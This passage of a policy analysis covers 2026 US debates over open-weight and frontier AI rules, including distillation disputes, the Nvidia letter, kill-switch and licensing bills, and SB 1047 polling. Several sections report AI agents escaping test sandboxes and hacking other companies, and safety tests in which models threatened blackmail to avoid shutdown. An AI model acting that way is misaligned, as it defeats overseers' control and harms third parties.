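The alleged theft was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In an April memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had promised a crackdown on foreign companies (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, but he also defended open models and said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in developing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that covertly distilled American models on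 a large scale and to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

Several people disputed the accusation against Moonshot, Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. They could not see how K3 could be a copy of Fable 5, which had come out only recently and then been offline for a while.

Accounts of broader restrictions came from unnamed sources. In 2025 officials had considered blacklisting several Chinese laboratories, discouraging the use of their models through a security advisory, and making American companies that hosted the models liable for any breach. Colleagues who did not want to hold back innovation stopped all three plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but K3 revived interest in them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back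 contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior officials then discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive.

Officials in Washington were targeting Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. Nobody there was pushing to ban open weights as such, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The table separates what the government did or threatened from what others reported, recommended or feared.

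| Measure | Whom it would affect | How far it got in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend foreigners' access | Users of two closed Anthropic models | The Commerce Department ordered it in June |
| Sanctions or blacklisting for covert distillation | Chinese developers | Bessent threatened it publicly in July |
| No dealings with Chinese makers of open models | US cloud companies | Officials discussed it and backed off, according to unnamed sources |
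| No Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and infrastructure operators | Two House committee chairmen recommended it in November |
| Ban on all open-weight models | Every developer | Opponents feared it, but the Council on Foreign Relations saw nobody pushing for it |

In early August officials were still negotiating over the use of Chinese models, separately from their broader AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September Congress advanced a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

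China could also cut off American users' access to future versions of its models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models.

### The Nvidia letter

On 24 July Nvidia and its allies published an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models the same day in his first post on X. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a copy of the letter with the signatures collected by August.

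The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and give customers control of their data. They admitted that developers can't control weights after release, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions".

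The security argument is the weakest part. Defenders need capable models, but a company could give hospitals and banks access to a closed one.

The letter never mentions China. Its signatories defended open weights in general, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese companies. This made it easier for many American firms to sign but left Kratsios and Bessent's complaint largely unanswered. The signatories' position on distillation was close to Kratsios's, since they defended ordinary distillation and accepted narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying.

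At first 77 organisations signed the letter, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. By August about 270 had signed, including three opponents of SB 1047: Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Google initially held back but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

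OpenAI's signature is poor evidence of what it believes. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI also said then that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", so it may not have changed its mind. But Masnick writes that the missing names had become the main story, which gave both late signers a reason to sign regardless of their views. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

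Only organisations signed the letter, so LeCun's name is not on it. His company, AMI Labs, did not sign, and neither did the AI Alliance, the nonprofit he advises. He had made most of the same arguments, so their absence is not evidence that he disagreed with the letter.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money and market power. Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which were planning to go public, had just as much to gain from weaker competition.

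### Anthropic's alternative

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would do nothing about criminals or about models that China's army might train in secret.

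He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. He argued that without American chips, China could not train more powerful models than the United States.
- It should deter large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
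- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable ones, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

The testing proposal resembles the narrower of Bengio's two suggestions to the Senate in 2023. Amodei wanted to test whether open models are more dangerous, and said new training methods might make them safer. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but a defence would take years even in the best case.

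Critics concentrated on distillation. Masnick considers it a form of learning, not theft, and points out that Anthropic itself paid a large settlement over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* makes a similar complaint about AI companies that trained on other people's work. It adds that worrying about capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the measures would fail. The objection about China applies much more to the chip controls than to the tests, which would cover American models too.

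Mishcon de Reya also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. The break-in is a good argument against treating closed models as safe, but Amodei was not asking for them to be treated that way, since his tests would have covered closed models too.

A common test could still affect open and closed developers very differently. Suppose a model can help someone make a biological weapon but has been trained to refuse. A closed developer could ask the tester to treat the refusals and its monitoring of customers as safeguards. A tester would have to examine an open model with the refusals removed, because anyone could remove them after release. The same model might pass if kept closed and fail if its developer wanted to publish the weights. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would also constrain open release,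 as LeCun feared.

Foreign developers are an even bigger problem for the proposal. Just Security suggests letting a model into the American market only if it passes the tests. But Amodei's own objection to a ban applies here too, because a criminal can download a model that American businesses may not use. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, which he thought possible at least for biological weapons.

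### LeCun's charge against Amodei

In October LeCun called Amodei "deluded" about AI risk in his interview with Forlini. On 22 November he shared a video of Amodei speaking to Congress and accused him of "hyping the dangers" to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, also reports that LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. LeCun called effective altruism a "messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic".

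The October and November accusations are hard to reconcile. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, whereas LeCun's November post describes someone using such warnings to gain control. Amodei could believe in the danger and also profit from rules against it, but then his profit would not be evidence that he was exaggerating.

The video was more than three years old and came from the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, at which Bengio also testified, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*, 2026). Amodei told the senators that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path" as they grew, and that once a developer releases a model without controls, it is "entirely out of your hands." The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal includes both quotations in its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles*.

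Those remarks don't amount to a call for a ban. In the printed record of the U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-108*), Amodei said there was room for small and medium-sized open models, and that he was not sure he objected to any released by then.

LeCun could have found better evidence elsewhere in the same hearing. When Blumenthal asked about "safety brakes", Amodei said that tests would sometimes be wrong and that "we also need a mechanism for recalling things". Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that required developers to be able to recall a model before releasing it would in effect ban open release of every model it covered, even if its text never mentioned open weights.

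LeCun also traced Amodei's alarm back to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI, where Amodei was a research executive, at first withheld the full version because of the risk of fake news. 观察者网 cites a later test by Cornell researchers in which the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half its size. So OpenAI gained little by holding back the full version. The result doesn't show that the fear was insincere, and both versions produced fairly credible text.

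Reports of lobbying are more relevant to the charge, but vague. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic urged officials to restrict their Chinese competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every few months leading laboratories "or their allies" had suggested banning open-source models, but did not name the laboratories. Amodei's denial is about bans on open weights as a category, so it could be true even if Anthropic had sought limits on particular Chinese companies. There is fair evidence that Anthropic favours rules that would burden open competitors, but not that it has tried to outlaw open models.

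### Hinton and Bengio

A commercial motive also can't explain why Bengio, who had no model to sell, gave the same warning. In the 2023 hearing he spoke about open source just before Amodei, who began his answer, "I strongly share Professor Bengio's view here." Bengio even wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, because a rich criminal might turn code that academics had published into something dangerous. Those boards would have placed a new burden on the researchers LeCun was defending.

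The second edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, described both the benefits of open-weight models and the dangers of a release that cannot be undone. This fits the conditional position he took in 2023, but the report was a collective work, so it is better evidence of what its contributors could agree on than of what he wanted Congress to do.

It is unclear whether Hinton or Bengio supported any of the restrictions that officials discussed that summer, or whether either had changed his mind about open weights. Their earlier arguments apply to models from any country. Hinton's comparison with fissile material applies as much to American weights as to Chinese ones, so a ban on Chinese models alone would have addressed only part of his concern. Bengio's tests would have stopped only dangerous models, whether Chinese or American.

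### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, presented the use of Chinese models as a threat to national security. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees began their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They extended it to the delivery company DoorDash in late July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). DoorDash also signed the Nvidia letter.

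In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models are worse in one respect, because developers can alter and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. But the chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the equipment took years. A company that keeps its software compatible with several models could probably switch sooner.

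The chairmen had stronger evidence of danger than officials had in July. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency, NIST, called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. The chairmen estimated that removing its safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing, and concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter, but leaves defenders very little time to repair their systems.

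Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it published the weights. Blacklisting may deprive a developer of American technology and customers, but it does not keep its models' weights off the internet.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. These measures would address the risk of hidden faults in a model that runs a power grid or handles government records. They would do little about hackers, who would ignore American procurement rules. In the South Korean bank break-ins that the chairmen cite, the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-developed tool with a DeepSeek model.

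The chairmen agree with LeCun that American companies need affordable open models, and they want the government to support an American open-weight initiative, which would reduce dependence on China. But if the initiative produced a model as good at hacking as Zhipu's, criminals could download it and strip its safeguards just as cheaply. The chairmen also recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The American models would need the same tests before release, as Amodei had proposed in July.

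## Autumn 2026: federal bills and calls for a regulator

In September 2026 Hinton went further than he had when he supported SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building more capable models as long as they tested them and took reasonable care. He told ABC Radio in Australia that nobody knew whether people could control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before finding out (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Members of Congress were meanwhile proposing measures ranging from a shutdown switch to prison sentences. By early December they had made three proposals that would let the federal government block a model's release.

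### Hinton backs a slowdown

Hinton was responding to an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published on 12 September. Amodei argued that companies had to slow down because AI capabilities had grown faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. He also wanted leading companies in democratic countries to agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities grow. Such agreements would need waivers from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products. He wanted to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as well.

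Hinton called the warning sensible. In February 2024 he had said he did not sign the 2023 pause letter because slowing down would not solve the problem. The two positions are compatible, since a slowdown could give researchers time to find a solution, but he had clearly become more willing to ask for a slowdown. He said most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. He also mentioned safety tests in which models had threatened to blackmail people to avoid being switched off. Such tests are much stronger evidence of what a model can do in a contrived situation than of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

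Hinton acknowledged how little anyone knows about the risk. Wood reports him saying that an honest estimate lies somewhere well above 1% and well below 99%. His earlier figure, a 10% to 20% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity, had by then been quoted on the Senate floor. That figure is a guess, and it sounds more precise than it is when a senator quotes it.

LeCun rejected the premise. In his October interview with Forlini, he called Amodei "deluded" about the risks and blamed the July break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, a slowdown would delay useful products and do less to prevent the next break-in than competent security would. But several companies disclosed similar incidents after July, so either poor sandboxes were common or capable agents are hard to contain. Bengio favors the second explanation, which makes the case for a slowdown much stronger.

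Newspapers called all three men "godfathers of AI", but by now they did not all agree on regulation. Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that "one of the so-called godfathers of AI" had urged in the Financial Times that AI be treated like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. LeCun accepts official approval for medical AI, but not for chatbots.

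### The shutdown bill

On 15 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill aimed at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Kennedy did not expect Congress to "get up off our ice-cold lazy butts" to pass anything broader. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, the attempt gives little indication of how many senators supported it.

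Two members of the House had introduced a similar measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

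Paul said Congress needed more facts before it wrote rules for the whole economy, and he asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. A law limited to the most powerful models would not require that, but shutting down those models would also disable the many ordinary products that run on them, as Anthropic's customers had learned in June.

Hinton objected for a different reason, telling CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. His ABC interview suggests why. He said the task was to make sure a superintelligent system never wants to cause harm, because it could do so in too many ways to list. A switch helps only while people can recognise the danger and the system can't prevent them from acting. Hinton's comment therefore doesn't count against having a switch for the models of 2026, but it does mean he can't be cited as supporting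 the idea that a switch is enough. A switch also can't shut down open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

### The Senate draft

Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

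The duty of care resembles SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care, but the blocking power could be stronger. California's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge before stopping a release. Under the arrangement Stan describes, the government would block the release first, and the company would have to go to court. The News International instead reported that federal authorities would seek injunctions, so the government would have to go to court, as under SB 1047.

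This difference would matter most for open weights. Suppose a court takes six months to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. If the government can block the release until the court rules, the developer loses six months of downloads but can publish later if it wins. If the government has to wait for a ruling and gets no temporary order, the developer can publish in the first week, and a government victory six months later would come too late to prevent the release.

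The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the ones California and New York had passed since the veto. This made the Senate draft awkward for Hinton and Bengio, who had endorsed New York's bill, because it would replace state laws that mainly require disclosure with a federal power to stop a release. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the government uses the power, and an administration that disliked regulation might never use it. LeCun had asked for consistent rules in 2023, but he did not want rules like a duty of care on developers. The text had not been published, so none of the three had anything definite to endorse.

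The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz emphasised biological and nuclear threats. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, judged the bill the most likely to lead to action that year but expected it to face difficulties. By 4 December, the bill was not among the three proposals that the newsletter Transformer considered serious.

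### A ban on superintelligence

Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio had already signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Their signatures are good evidence that they agreed with the aim of the Sanders and Casar bill, but not that they endorsed its penalties or wording.

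The wording matters more here than in a law that only requires reports. A criminal law based on training computation would cover some harmless models, and under one based on measured intelligence, engineers might learn they had broken the law only after doing so. The nuclear comparison also differs from Hinton's. He compared releasing existing weights to spreading fissile material, whereas Sanders and Casar would punish people for building a future system. Their proposal would not address open-weight models that can already help with a cyberattack.

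If LeCun is right that world models are a better route to intelligence than language models, the ban on superintelligence would eventually restrict AMI Labs more than OpenAI.

### The scientists' letter of 13 October

On 13 October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 other scientists in publishing an open letter with a narrower demand. It concerned "containment failures", incidents in which an AI model escapes its developer's testing environment. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that the signatories asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a record of failures. Companies would report every security incident that involved such a failure, and the public would eventually learn of it. The signatories also wanted more research on AI safety and containment. They warned that without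 these measures, incidents would become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure.

The body Riehl describes, called a regulator in the headline, would serve as a standards organisation and an accident registry. It would not license models or stop their release. Two weeks earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested something closer to a regulator, a "technology stability board" that would oversee testing, release and incident reports.

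The proposal's modest design makes it more practical, because a registry needs only reports, not the server inspections that Hinton doubted countries would accept. But a company can leave out an incident that nobody else has noticed, and an international body without inspectors might never find out. Publishing reports too early could also show criminals how a model broke out, which is a good reason to make them public only "eventually".

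California and New York already required companies to report some incidents to a state office. An international record would also let a laboratory in London learn from a failure in San Francisco. It would provide evidence on the question that divided LeCun and Bengio after July, supporting LeCun's explanation if most failures involved misconfigured networks and forgotten passwords, and Bengio's if models often escaped from well-built environments.

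LeCun could have accepted much of the letter on his own reasoning, since common standards are an obvious remedy for sandboxes that are "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio had called it a dangerous myth that better sandboxes would solve the problem, but his support for the letter is consistent with that, since he can think containment insufficient and still want it done properly. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said its authors had consulted people in both AI and computer security. Its demands suit the security experts at least as well as those who fear extinction.

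### Three proposals in December

In early December, members of Congress had three detailed proposals before them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares the three proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
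|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Status on 4 December | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards |
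| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act had changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Uniform rules were part of the original bill's appeal to Republicans, so the change may be why he is not a sponsor.

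Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favoured the bill, explained that the July version had two layers of checks. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. An auditor would then certify that the company was following it. This addressed a weakness of California's SB 53, under which a company can comply by carrying out a poor plan. The department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

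The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) said such a plan had to cover how the company defined and assessed catastrophic risks, protected its weights, responded to incidents, and decided when to deploy a model or use it internally. The new regulator would have 180 days to write minimum requirements. It could also raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds that determined which companies the law covered. Higher thresholds would keep smaller companies exempt as training runs grew, but they could not extend the law to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

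The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, comes closest to the licensing that Bengio asked the Senate for in 2023, though he later supported SB 1047 without it. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law, which makes the idea less radical than it was in 2023. Schiff had already called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published in September, the day after Amodei promised to admit some.

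The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can get access to the company's code and computers long before any customer sees it. But evaluators would not necessarily have prevented the July break-in, which happened when a model escaped from a test. The tests also have to be contained, as the October letter proposed.

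The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company improves its models or increases the resources used to develop them. Suppose that a company increases its training computation 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, and that better methods also triple what it gets from each operation every year. Its effective computation grows 12.3-fold a year, so a tenfold gain takes 11 months. If CAISI only let the company double its computation each year, effective computation would still grow sixfold a year, and the same gain would take about 15 months, only four months longer. A limit on capabilities could cause a longer delay, but officials would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

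CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues conclude could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other provision in the three proposals comes as close to Hinton's position in September. But most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, it would be about eight times as high by then. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

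None of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act relied on the laureates when they announced its outline. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer cited "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" without naming any. Jacobs pointed instead to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Wiener had needed famous scientists to make the danger credible in 2024, but by late 2026 the sponsors of a much stronger measure could cite actual incidents.

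### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

The SAFE AI draft could, in two ways, stop developers from publishing the most capable models, even though none of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans publishing weights.

The first is the test before release. Like the tests Amodei proposed in July, it would be harder for open models to pass because an evaluator could not count refusals that users can remove. How many failed would depend on the standards. Most open releases could continue if the Commerce Secretary blocked only models that gave substantial new help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, but none could pass if the developer had to be able to withdraw the model.

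The second is liability. The draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is narrower than the liability LeCun and Ng feared in 2024. If a criminal uses a fine-tuned copy to attack a power grid, the clause would probably not make the original developer liable, because the attack is not an unintended action by the model. Accidents are a harder case. Suppose company A publishes an agent's weights, and a small accounting firm runs a copy and tells it to find a missing invoice. The agent then breaks into a supplier's computers.

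If the copy still counts as A's model, A could owe damages for thousands of copies that it can't monitor or fix, and few companies would publish a capable agent on those terms. If the copy doesn't count, A could escape liability by publishing the weights, while a competitor that kept its model closed and monitored it would remain liable, which would reward the riskier choice. Congress could avoid both results by holding A responsible only for faults it could have found before release, and holding whoever runs the agent responsible for how they use it.

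The claim that the draft would end open release is therefore plausible for the most capable models but too strong for ordinary ones. It also applies only to American developers, because Commerce Department evaluators could not work inside Moonshot or Zhipu without those companies' consent, and blocking a model in the United States would not remove it from foreign websites.

On 22 November, ten days before the draft text appeared, LeCun had accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed. Parts of the draft do resemble Amodei's September essay, notably the evaluators inside companies and the limits on growth in training computation. Those limits could protect the leaders. If one company trains with ten times as much computation as another and both may only double it each year, the second never catches up. An exemption for developers behind the frontier would fix this.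 The capture argument is weaker elsewhere, because the draft would also make Anthropic liable for its agents' actions and let officials bar it from automating its own research.

### Bills, drafts and the law

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by 4 December. The shutdown measures, the Sanders and Casar ban, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act were still bills. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft on which its sponsors were seeking comments, and the Senate negotiators' plan was known only through press reports. The laws in force on frontier developers' safety plans were state laws. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, had set an executive deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

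The bills also had little time left. The House's *FRONTIER Act* is a bill of the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats were about to control, and President Trump could still veto whatever it passed.

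## What the endorsements changed and whose predictions held

An endorsement from a Turing laureate might win legislators' votes, change a bill's text, persuade the public or attract press coverage, and each effect would leave different evidence. Evidence of a won vote would be a legislator who changed position after hearing from the scientist and preferably said why. Evidence of a changed bill would have to include an amendment that matched something the scientist had asked for. To measure an effect on the public, a pollster would have to show the endorsement to a random half of the respondents and compare the two halves' answers. To measure an effect on the press, a researcher would have to compare coverage of similar bills with and without famous supporters.

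### Votes and amendments

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before Hinton or Bengio appeared on the bill's lists of supporters, so their endorsements can't explain that vote. The Assembly voted after their August letter, but no legislator appears to have said publicly that the letter changed a vote.

The best-documented case of politicians relying on an expert involves an opponent of the bill, Fei-Fei Li, who published her article against it on 6 August. Nine days later eight Democrats in Congress sent Newsom a letter urging a veto, and Nancy Pelosi issued her own statement the next day. Jacobin reports that both prominently cited Li's article. But politicians also cite experts to support positions they already hold. The American Prospect calculated that the letter's first three signatories had received $4.2 million over the years from AI companies and investors,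 other software firms in groups opposed to the bill, and these firms' employees.

Legislators also had reasons to regulate AI apart from what any scientist said. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told KQED during the 2024 session that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates".

Companies had more influence on the bill's text than the laureates did. Many of the August amendments matched requests from Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz, whereas the professors' letter asked for no changes. Brookings says that possible misrepresentations of the bill also influenced the final amendment. The rewording of the shutdown duty is a likely example, because the duty probably already exempted downloaded copies. Bengio's clearest influence on any text was in Europe, where he chaired a group that drafted part of the code of practice.

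Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul weakened before signing. SB 53 became law, and Wiener's publicity for it did not name them. The two bills they endorsed were stricter than SB 53 and would have met more resistance anyway, so these outcomes don't show that their support hurt either bill.

### Polls on SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls and got opposite results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports its July results, and AIPI (2024) gives the wording of the questions. The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored the opposing poll, and its questions appear in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). In September, AIPI's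 director and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, agreed on the wording of another AIPI poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | AIPI, July 2024 | Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 California voters | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Description of the bill | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes if developers lacked proper precautions | A new state agency, and large fines for small start-ups | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board, and lawsuits by the attorney general |
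| Arguments for | Risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies and jobs leaving | Concentrated power, harm to open source |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Chance can't explain the 34-point gap in support between the August and September polls, since each had a margin of error of only three or four points. The wording probably explains most of it. People who took the Chamber's poll read that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and read nothing about catastrophes. Only companies that had spent over $100 million on training a model could be fined that much. One question earlier, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California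 within five years, more than half as many as the state then had.

Senator Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that it had taken the question's wording from the bill. That was true of the reference to a new agency, which Wiener removed from the bill three days after the polling ended, but not of the reference to start-ups.

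AIPI's July question was fairer but not neutral. It mentioned developers who "did not take appropriate precautions", so opposing the bill could feel like excusing carelessness. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm got 77% support in May with a question that included no argument against the bill. The September wording is the best guide because a critic helped write it.

AIPI's September poll also tested the main disagreement between Bengio and LeCun. It found that 54% of voters worried more about bad actors using AI, and 31% about power concentrated in big technology companies and closed models. Opinions on who should regulate were less settled. In Rosenblatt's survey, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. A month later, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. The condition about Congress probably explains much of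 the difference.

### Whether famous names persuade the public

In another September question, AIPI named supporters including Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union, and opponents including Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. It did not name LeCun. Respondents sided with the supporters by 48% to 33%, a lead of 15 points, compared with 37 points when the question was about the bill itself.

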